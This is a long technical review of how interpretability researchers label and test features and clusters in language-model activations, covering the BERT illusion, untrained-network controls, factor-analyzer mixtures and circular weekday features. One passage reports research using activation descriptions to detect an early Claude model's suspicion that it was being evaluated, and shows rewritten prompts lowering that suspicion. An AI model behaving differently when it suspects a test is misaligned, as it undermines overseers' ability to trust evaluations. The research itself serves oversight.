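Both tests need much less computation than simulation, but they share its weakness when the negative examples are random. Suppose a label fits every text on which a feature is active, and also 5% of the texts on which it isn't. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts, a judge who applies the label correctly will be right about 97 times out of 100. But if the feature is active on only one text in 1,000 across the corpus, about 50 inactive texts will fit the label for every active one, so the feature will be active on only about 2% of the texts that fit. In the same way, "legal text" can score well as a label for a cluster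 that contains only section numbers in statutes. The test would be far harder to pass if the negatives were texts that fit the label or one of its rivals.

Scores also depend on how the researchers set up the test. According to its subtitle, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline. Detection scores of 0.8 in one study and 0.7 in another may differ because the studies used different texts, prompts or judges, so only scores from an identical set-up are safe to compare.

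Practice has changed relatively little. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) labelled SAE features in diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. They generated the labels by showing a language model the tokens with the strongest activations. A separate judge then used each label to predict which texts would activate the feature, and its accuracy was the score. Other researchers also strengthen a feature and check whether the output changes as its label implies. But Feldhus and Kopf (2025) found in a survey of the field that most automated scores were still correlational, and they called for stress tests on adversarial and unfamiliar text.

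### Where the labelling model goes wrong

The most common fault is a label that is too broad. Specht and colleagues tried to prevent this when they studied clusters in nine models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B. They recorded 100,000 activations per layer, compressed them to 50 dimensions and looked for dense regions. Unlike k-means, their method leaves out tokens that lie in no dense region, and the median share of tokens it placed in a cluster was only 45%. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, then labelled the clusters.

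For each cluster, Mistral received up to 20 of the most frequent tokens, four sentences cut at the token, and the ten most frequent next tokens that the full model predicted. Mistral had to write a label of two to six words and avoid vague ones such as "abbreviations", "fragments" or "legal terms" unless all the tokens shared that exact property. It was also instructed to treat the predicted tokens as secondary evidence in the first 40% of the layers, treat them as moderately informative in the middle layers, and give them heavy weight in the last 30%.

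This design is sensible because the labeller always sees the next token, which is one of the usual rival explanations for a cluster. But the instructions also shape the labels, so if late-layer labels mention the model's predictions more often, the cause could be either the layers or the prompt. Some labels were still vague, such as "Common English words" and "Function words and metals". The second probably describes a cluster with no single theme, and requiring a short name hides that.

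Specht and colleagues call their labels "hypotheses for inspection". They don't score them, and they keep them out of the clustering and all comparisons between models. They sort the clusters by type using a separate prompt that omits the labels. In Qwen3-8B, 53% of clusters were classed as syntactic and 40% as semantic. The current token and its context were judged the best explanation for 96% of clusters, and the predicted token alone for none. That last result is hard to interpret because the prompt described the predicted tokens as auxiliary evidence, and the sorting relies on the same model's unchecked judgement.

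One of their experiments does separate meaning from wording. A translation works well as a contrast text because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. Specht and colleagues tested 5,000 pairs of English and Mandarin sentences on clusters they had found in both languages, and measured how much the two sentences in each pair used the same clusters, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). In Qwen3-8B, the average overlap was 0.244. It was still 0.201 after they shuffled the pairs so that the sentences no longer matched. Most of the overlap therefore did not depend on what the particular sentences meant, and may have come from punctuation or sentence structure. In GPT-2, whose training data was mainly English, shuffling made almost no difference.

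A labelling model that sees too few examples may just list them. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the 16 strongest contexts for each of 36,864 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small model. One of the labels covers file extensions, abbreviations such as the "M" in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". This label may well be accurate for the 16 contexts, but it gives no rule for predicting whether the feature will activate on new text.

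Other labels in the set probably describe markup in the prompt. Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked the active token in each context with double angle brackets, and several labels mention these brackets as if they were part of the original text. They then arranged the features on a map according to their labels, and "placeholder markers" of this kind appear on it as a group of concepts. Some of the source texts may have contained such brackets, but a quick search of the unmarked text would show whether they did.

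Feldhus and Kopf add that labels vary with the prompt and with the model that writes them, so a simple check is to have two models label the same cluster independently. If the labels disagree, both can go on the list of rivals. A label that both models agree on still needs testing, since they may have made the same mistake from the same snippets.

### Descriptions of single activations

Most labelling methods start from the texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from the activation itself. Their system, which they built at Anthropic, uses two networks made from the model under study. The verbalizer takes a single activation and writes a description of up to a few paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training improves both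 together, and the measure of success is

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the mean activation and E an average over many texts. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two networks could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

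However, a description can support a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. The verbalizer made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more often true. Someone labelling a cluster could use the verbalizer to describe a sample of its members, then add the recurring themes to the list of rivals. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recurrence only within single texts, so we don't know whether claims that recur across the members of a cluster are also more often true.

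A claim about the model's internal computation is harder to judge than a claim about the input, which a reader can check against the text. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is unlikely to be an accurate account of the computation, but the post does not classify it as false, because nobody can rule out that it is accurate.

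Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and test them by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The team suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

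They also used contrast texts to test a more abstract label, the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They expected this suspicion to appear less often in the descriptions if the prompts looked more like real use, so they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. This result fits the label, but it would also fit a label for text that looks like an exam. In one example, the rewriting turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual request from someone who had just made the compound, which removed both the look of an exam and the grounds for suspicion. A prompt in which a student pastes in a real exam question and asks for help would distinguish the two labels, because it looks like an exam but is ordinary use.

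## Convincing examples without a concept in BERT and in untrained networks

A label can fit every example a researcher reads and still fail on text from another source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found neurons that seemed to encode one concept on one corpus and a different concept on another. In 2025, another team found features that scored as interpretable in untrained networks with random weights.

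### One neuron and three themes

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave BERT sentences and, for each one, recorded the final-layer activation of a special token that BERT places at the start of its input. Researchers often treat this activation as a summary of the sentence. It has 768 coordinates, which the team called neurons. To interpret a neuron, they sorted the sentences by its value and read the ten with the highest values.

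They first tried this on questions from the website Quora. The top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a reasonable label. On passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. It is hard to think of a useful label that covers all three sets of sentences.

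### Neurons against random directions

To find out how common this was, the team used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 from Quora, 58,645 from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia more generally and 198,085 from novels. Annotators read sentences in sets of ten. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences from one corpus. The annotators knew the corpus but not which kind of set it was. Two people judged each set, and any shared property counted as a pattern, even sentence length.

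| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top sentences for random directions looked coherent as often as those for neurons, even though a random direction mixes all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions and there is no reason to expect it to represent anything. When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and 5.1 for random sentences. Coherent top examples are therefore no evidence that a particular neuron encodes a concept, because an arbitrary direction would probably have produced them too.

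The samples are small. The gap between random sentences and the other two groups is too wide to be chance, but the difference between neurons and random directions has a margin of error of about 20 points, so neurons could still be somewhat more coherent than random directions. Each corpus supplied only five to eight of the neuron sets, and three of the six from novels had a pattern that both annotators saw.

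The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Some of that variety may come from within a single corpus, since one set can contain more than one pattern.

The study also used whole-sentence activations, while most clusters and features in later work consist of single tokens. A set of tokens can look coherent just because the same word recurs, so the 82% figure may not apply to them. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed repeating the study with token activations. They also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed that the illusion occurs there too.

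### Why the far end of a direction looks coherent

The main explanation is geometric, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show it. The example has two corpora with three topics each, and sentences on the same topic lie close together. The directions u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.6, −0.8) are arbitrary.

| Corpus | Topic | Position | Score on u | Score on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (5, 1) | **3.8** | 2.2 |
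| Questions | Cooking | (4, −1) | 1.6 | **3.2** |
| Questions | Mathematics | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Battles | (1, 5) | **4.6** | −3.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Geography | (−1, 4) | 2.6 | −3.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Biology | (0, 3) | 2.4 | **−2.4** |

The top questions for u are all about songs, and its top encyclopedia sentences are all about battles. For v, the themes are cooking and biology. Every direction has some group of sentences at its far end, and they resemble one another because they are neighbours in the space. Each corpus fills a different part of the space, so the group at the far end changes with the corpus.

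Bolukbasi and colleagues checked both parts of this explanation. A linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy from the activations alone, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of activation space.

The evidence about neighbours is weaker. For each direction, the team compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between these two sets of similarities averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear overall (p = 0.0004), but not within two of the four corpora. The team concluded that the patterns come primarily from local similarity. But an overlap of 0.026 is very small, so local similarity contributes but may not be the main cause.

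A sentence that lies far from all the others can also score highly on many directions at once. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most distant 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 10%, so these outliers don't explain it. Dividing each activation by its length left the top sentences mostly unchanged. It is still worth checking whether the same few examples appear for different directions.

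The readers themselves also differed. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's activations could be organised around a concept. A global concept has a direction along which its examples become steadily more common, from any starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster of examples with no such direction.

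To look for the first two kinds, the team used words as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's value, split it into five equal parts, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one part to the next. Five numbers in random order would steadily rise or fall with probability 2/5!, or 1.7%. The actual rate was between 23% and 30% in any one corpus, but only 1.9% in all four at once.

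Most of the steady trends were therefore specific to some of the corpora. But 1.9% is far more than chance would produce in four independent corpora, so some directions do have a consistent relationship with certain words, mostly common ones such as "can", "is", "was" and "she". Reading only the top ten sentences would be a poor way to find these trends, because each sentence has many other properties and the trend appears only over the neuron's whole range.

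Local concepts can be real despite the illusion. Questions about songs seem to lie close together in BERT's activation space, and k-means might well find them. But it is a mistake to attribute their theme to a neuron that happens to have high values in that region.

Clusters need a test on a second corpus too, because a cluster that contains only songs in text from Quora may contain other things in different text. For this test, the researcher keeps the centroids fixed, assigns tokens from the new corpus to them, and reads the new members. New members count only if they are about as close to the centroid as the original ones were. If few are that close, the corpus may lack the concept, as novels lack section numbers from statutes. If many are that close but have a different theme, the label is wrong or too narrow.

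*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) draws the same lesson from the BERT study and recommends either choosing the dataset carefully or confirming an explanation on several datasets. *Position* (2026), a paper about studying models through their training, suggests choosing a shift in the data that preserves the proposed mechanism but breaks the competing shortcuts. For "song titles", the new data could be dialogue from novels in which characters discuss songs without asking what the songs mean.

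### Whether mixed web text solves the problem

Using a broad corpus like the Pile reduces the problem with narrow corpora, because the researcher records activations from many kinds of text. But the top examples can still come from a single source. In the invented example above, mixing the two corpora leaves battles but no songs among the top examples for u.

A result from the BERT study suggests that this would happen often. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of top-ten scores between every pair of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other. Merging those two corpora would give a top ten drawn entirely from the higher-scoring one, and the label would probably describe that corpus.

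A quick check is to count how many sources the top examples come from. The Pile records which of its 22 collections each document came from, and for other web text the site's domain can serve as the source. If p_s is the share of examples from source s, then 1/Σp_s² gives the effective number of sources. Twenty examples spread evenly over five sources score 5. If 18 come from one source and the other two come from two different sources, the score is 1/(0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 1.2. The score for random tokens from the corpus serves as a baseline. Counting documents also helps, since twenty snippets from one long document amount to little more than one example.

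A low count is only a warning, because a genuine cluster of mathematical notation would come mostly from scientific papers. The next step is to read the strongest examples from each source side by side, which repeats the BERT comparison within a single corpus. Each example should be shown with its score, because the best example from a source may still be weak.

Results can also change between two samples of similar text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored a pool of about 250 SAE features on both the Pile and C4. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on each corpus overlapped 0.68 times as much as expected by chance. Two random lists of ten from 250 share only 0.4 features on average, so the two lists had almost nothing in common, and their overlap was hardly different from chance.

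The features' ranking changed about as much between two random samples of the same corpus as it did between the two corpora, which suggests that much of the instability is noise from the choice of examples. The change between corpora therefore doesn't show that the features meant different things on each. It makes sense to repeat the analysis on a second sample from the first corpus before moving to another, because a difference between corpora is informative only if it is larger than the difference between samples.

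### Features in untrained transformers

Comparing a direction with random ones tests whether it is special within a trained model, but checking whether the structure depends on training requires an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs on trained and untrained versions of Pythia, a family of open models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

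They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model at the start of its training. For the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings and unembedding. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it occurred.

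The team trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text and sampled 100 features from each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the features and then took the fuzzing test on marked tokens. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, and both scored far better than the control. Scores were also similar on the detection test. For the smaller models, they stayed similar when the team trained the SAEs on ten times as much text.

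The examples suggest why. One feature from a model at the start of training was active on the word "trainers", whether it referred to tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a fully random model, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Random layers evidently preserve enough of a token's embedding for an SAE to detect the token, and the fuzzing test is easy once a judge has worked out which word activates the feature.

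The labels could make these features seem more abstract than they were. The labelling model described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Someone who read only that label might think the feature encoded an abstract concept, but the snippets show a single token.

The label in the BERT study was wrong because neuron 221 was not selective for songs. In an untrained network, a label such as "the token 'trainers'" could be right, with high precision and recall. But the network has not learned to use the word for anything, so the feature encodes it only in the sense that an observer could infer the word from the feature.

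Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the models. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature active on one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the average rose from layer to layer, while in random models it stayed low. In the largest model, some trained features were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. In the random versions, the more tokens a feature covered, the worse its label tended to fit.

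The noise control had the highest entropy and the worst labels, so high entropy alone does not indicate a concept. A feature is better evidence of a concept when it covers many different tokens and its label still predicts them.

It is unclear why random networks produce such tidy features. Heap and colleagues suggest that text might already consist of sparse, overlapping features, which random layers preserve. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D mixes them, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same form with WD in place of D. Alternatively, random networks might add sparse structure. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both ideas, and they left the question open.

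Their conclusion is also limited. They say that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra. They originally titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and later changed the title to one about the metrics. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter said several interpretability researchers held a similar view, that the results were valid but the automated labelling pipeline could partly explain them.

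*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists many signs that the field's findings are statistically fragile, including this result, the BERT illusion, and patching experiments that produce their effect through an alternative pathway. The title refers to a brain-imaging demonstration in which a careless analysis appeared to show activity in a dead salmon.

### Controls that do separate learned structure from chance

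Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline used random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random values; these weights largely determine which inputs activate each feature. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each feature direction move at most 37 degrees from its random start.

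On layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen features scored 0.88 on a detection test, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Another test involved editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak there. On that test, the soft-frozen SAE matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary one.

These figures are less damaging to SAEs than they sound, because the soft-frozen baseline can still learn a great deal. A direction that has moved 37 degrees can be 0.8 parts random and 0.6 parts learned. The stricter baselines did worse. With fixed directions, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on the detection test. But a probe that used the single best feature for a concept did about as well with fixed random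 directions as with the ordinary SAE. Among tens of thousands of features, one will often match a given concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

Ordinary SAEs outperform the random baselines by more on harder tests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a lead of 3.0% to 7.9% when probes could use five features. Fixed random directions also did markedly worse at controlling how a model works out who receives something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to".

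Some methods find almost nothing in an untrained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small sets of raw coordinates and ran the same search on trained and random versions of three models. The trained and random versions scored 0.801 and 0.608 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B, where 0.5 is chance. Without labels, the search returned one feature from 600 attempts on the random models, and its tokens included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". Each comparison used only one random initialisation, but the gaps are similar in all three models.

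The same controls work for clusters, with a random token and its nearest neighbours in place of a random direction. If those neighbours look as coherent as the cluster's members, the cluster's coherence may come from the general tendency of similar tokens to lie together, and it doesn't show that the cluster is a natural group. A later study of Gemma-2-9B used null clusters for a similar purpose.

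One could also repeat the Qwen run on a copy of the model with random weights. The cluster "in within medical contexts" would be interesting to check because its label depends on the surrounding text. Untrained attention still mixes earlier tokens into each activation, so a passage full of medical words could affect the activations for "in" even in the random model. If the trained model separated medical uses of "in" much better than the random one, that would be evidence that it had learned something.

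## Variation inside a cluster, from film genres to weekdays

A label such as "film genres" describes what a cluster's members have in common, but some of the differences between them are systematic too. In the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, Shafran and colleagues found a region for genres in which fantasy lies in one direction from the centre and spy stories in another. The centre and the layout around it need separate labels and separate evidence, because a researcher can correctly identify a cluster as being about genres but misinterpret how the genres are arranged within it.

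### A centre and ten axes

k-means keeps only the centroid of each cluster, so it can't describe a layout. Shafran and colleagues instead use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s that gives each region its own centre and its own axes of variation. An activation x in region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z_k + ε

Here μ_k is the region's centre. The columns of the matrix W_k are the axes, the directions in which members of this region tend to differ, and z_k holds the activation's coordinates along them. The noise ε covers whatever the axes leave out. The model assumes that the coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and that the noise is independent in each dimension, so every region is a bell-shaped cloud with covariance

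C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share.

The shape of the cloud affects which activations belong to it. For each region, the model computes a responsibility, which is the probability that the activation came from that region:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x | μ_j, C_j)

where π_k is the overall share of activations in region k and N is the normal density. Suppose region A has its centre at (0, 0) and varies mainly up and down, with variances of 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. Region B has its centre at (6, 0) and varies mainly from side to side, with variances of 10 and 1. The point (2.5, 0) is nearer to A's centre, so k-means would put it in A. But A rarely extends that far sideways, and B often does. If the two regions are equally common, the point is exp((2.5²/1 − 3.5²/10)/2), or about 12, times more likely to have come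 from B.

As in any subspace, the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. For any rotation Q, (W_kQ)(W_kQ)ᵀ = W_kW_kᵀ, so the data determine only the subspace that the axes span. Suppose one axis of a genre region runs from comedy to horror and another from books to television. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, one axis runs from funny books to frightening television and the other from funny television to frightening books. The first pair is easier to name, but both pairs describe the subspace equally well.

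Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve of these mixtures, at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten axes per region. Each fit started from k-means centroids. Training then adjusted the centres and axes together to make the 100 million activations from the Pile as probable as possible.

Ten axes capture only a modest share of the variation inside a region. When the team replaced each activation with its nearest k-means centroid, the squared error was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of a mixture with the same number of regions. The axes therefore remove roughly 23% to 33% of the error left by the centroids alone. Most of the differences between members lie outside the subspace, so a label for the layout within it doesn't describe them.

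### Reading both ends of an axis

To label a centre, the team took 25 contexts with a high likelihood under the region and looked for a shared theme. To label an axis, they took the 12 contexts with the highest coordinates on it and the 12 with the lowest, and labelled the two ends separately. The choice of positive end is arbitrary, and they found that both ends usually had a theme. GPT-5-mini assigned the labels, and people checked a sample.

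They also moved activations towards a centre or along an axis and noted which output tokens became more likely. These are the results for two regions of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Change to the activation | Region for genres | Region for "National" |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the centre | thriller, horror, sitcom, romance | Association, Institute, Museum, Championship |
| Along axis 1 | fantasy, tale, RPG, adventure | Register, Historic |
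| Along axis 2 | sitcom, television, series, show | League, Football, Hockey |
| Along axis 3 | detective, espionage, spy, saga | Commission, Committee, Congress |

Shafran and colleagues call the genre region broad because it contains many different words on one theme. The other region is narrow because it centres on one token, "National", and its axes separate the contexts in which that token appears. The promoted tokens are words that often follow it, as in "National Hockey League". The second axis could therefore encode either that the text is about sport or that the model predicts a sporting word next. A contrast text such as "After the hockey final, the players went hiking in Yosemite National" would help separate these explanations, because the topic is sport but the next word is almost certainly "Park".

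In Gemma-2-2B, the share of narrow regions grew as the team added regions, while most of Llama's regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000 of them. Gemma's activations seem to group mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture, such as how each model normalises its activations, may partly explain this.

The number of regions also affects what counts as layout inside a region. Fantasy and spy stories are two directions within one region here, but a finer fit could give each its own region. Neighbouring regions often have related themes. GPT-5-mini compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. The study gives no such figures for randomly chosen regions, so it is hard to tell how much of this overlap is due to the regions being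 close together.

### Missing answers and an unclear sample

The annotators could also answer that a set of examples had no pattern. People and GPT-5-mini both rarely did, and Shafran and colleagues left this answer out of the results. Nearly every axis may have a clear theme, or people may find a theme in almost any set of extreme examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did with random directions in BERT.

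Trying to label two kinds of random axes would help to decide what the labels are evidence for. If randomly rotated axes in the same subspace were just as easy to label, the labels would not be evidence for the axes that the fit produced. If ten random directions through the same centre were also as easy to label, the labels would not be evidence for the subspace either.

People also disagreed about whether a theme was semantic, such as a topic, or syntactic, such as punctuation. Across the themes of 58 axes, their average agreement was κ = 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5-mini agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other, at 0.44. Telling broad regions from narrow ones was much easier, and three annotators and GPT-5-mini agreed on all 29 examples.

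The size of the main sample is unclear. Shafran and colleagues write that they sampled 250 regions from every mixture, "600 in total", but 250 from each of twelve mixtures would make 3,000, and a total of 600 would mean 50 from each. A share near one half has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 250 regions and 14 with 50, so if they sampled 50 per mixture, modest differences between settings could be noise.

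### Steering, patching and the comparison with SAEs

To test the labels for centres, the team moved activations part of the way towards each of 250 randomly chosen centres while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's label, and the team kept the best result for each centre from 15 steering strengths. In Gemma-2-2B, the median score was about twice that of SAE features. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about a third higher, though the result was weaker at layer 8.

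Both methods scored low. In a preliminary run on Gemma, centres averaged 0.24 and SAE features 0.195, out of a possible 2. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method. The team wrote its own labels for the regions but took those for the SAE features from Neuronpedia. A low score can mean that the label was poor, even if steering had a clear effect.

A patching experiment gives better evidence about layout. The team fitted smaller mixtures to prompts from a benchmark, then patched selected parts of an activation from one prompt into another. For facts about places, such as their continent, the centres alone worked about as well as the centres and axes together. But accuracy in Gemma fell from 80% to 39% without the axes when the task involved the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. One set of axes for the whole space, with no separate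 regions, reached only 35%. So the model seems to use information that depends on both the region and the position within it. The experiment doesn't test any label for the regions found in web text, because a supervised search chose which parts to patch.

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of an activation each method makes interpretable. They split 50 activations into parts and calculated what share of the parts' total length came from those judged interpretable. The average share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs.

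This comparison favours the mixtures in at least two ways. First, a mixture gives two parts, the centre and the offset from it, while an SAE gives one part for every active feature. A language model had to judge each feature's existing description relevant to the context. Second, the centre may be much longer than the offset, and it includes the overall mean activation if the team did not subtract that first. With a centre of length 10 and an offset of length 2, an acceptable label for the centre alone gives a score of 0.83.

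Their method for judging the offset is still worth copying. Annotators compared an activation's ten nearest neighbours in the region's subspace with the ten farthest points, and looked for a property that the neighbours shared and the distant points lacked. The result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because rotating the axes leaves these distances unchanged.

The mixtures usually rebuild activations less accurately than SAEs. Shafran and colleagues say this holds in every setting, but their figures contain exceptions. The mixture with 32,000 regions had a lower error at layer 18 of Gemma, and all three mixtures had a lower error at layer 8 of Llama.

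### How similar SAE features revealed a circle

The features of an SAE can also have a layout that doesn't show when they are read one at a time. The best-known case is in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which looked for groups of related features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

Suppose a model places the weekdays on a circle. An SAE could represent the circle with two features that span its plane, but both would have to be active on most days, and SAE training penalises every active feature. The penalty is lower if the SAE learns many features that each cover a small part of the circle. Neighbouring features will then point in similar directions.

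Engels and colleagues used this similarity to find the groups. In the simpler of their two methods, they linked every pair of features whose cosine similarity was above a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. If seven features were evenly spaced on a flat circle, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and features two steps apart would have one of −0.22. A threshold of 0.5 would join all seven through their neighbours, but one of 0.7 would leave them all separate.

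They then rebuilt the activations using only the features in one cluster and plotted the result along its principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. In GPT-2, one cluster contained the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had circles of weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first reflected how strongly the features were active overall, so someone who plotted only the first two could have missed them.

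### Testing that the circle is not two features

A plane can also contain two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some choice of perpendicular axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog.

They measured this with two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations, so a low value means the parts are nearly independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line, so it is high when one part is usually inactive. A feature that needs two dimensions should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

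Passing both tests doesn't show that the feature is a continuous ring, because seven points spaced evenly around a circle also pass. Even with the least favourable rotation, six of the points form three pairs, each sharing a first coordinate, so knowing that coordinate narrows the second to at most two values. The mutual information is then log₂7 − 6/7, or 1.95 bits. A line can pass through at most two of the points, so the mixture index is about 29%.

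Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th on a combination of the two indices, the years 15th and the months 28th. With a different combination, the months dropped to 105th. Engels and colleagues had already found these three clusters by looking at plots, and they could not say why so few of the others were interpretable. The indices can help researchers choose which clusters to examine, but a high rank is not evidence that a cluster's label is correct.

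### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the same kind of circles but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can have the circles without being able to use them for this task.

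For the two larger models, they trained a probe to find a plane in which the activations at the day's name form a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. Without this averaging, the model might recover the original day from another part of the activation. In early layers, the intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

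The probe needed labelled prompts, whereas the clustering of SAE features had found its plane without them. Engels and colleagues compared the two planes in Mistral, using labels in the SAE plane only to locate each day on the circle. At layer 8, where both planes were fitted, the probe's plane was slightly more effective. The average logit difference between the old answer and the new one was −2.58 with the probe's plane and −2.01 with the SAE plane, or odds of about 13 to 1 and 7 to 1 in favour of the new answer. When the same planes were used at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the probe's plane left the two answers about equally likely.

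Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle is the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found the circle in Llama-3.1-8B, at the token that names the day or month. But they found that the model works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle.

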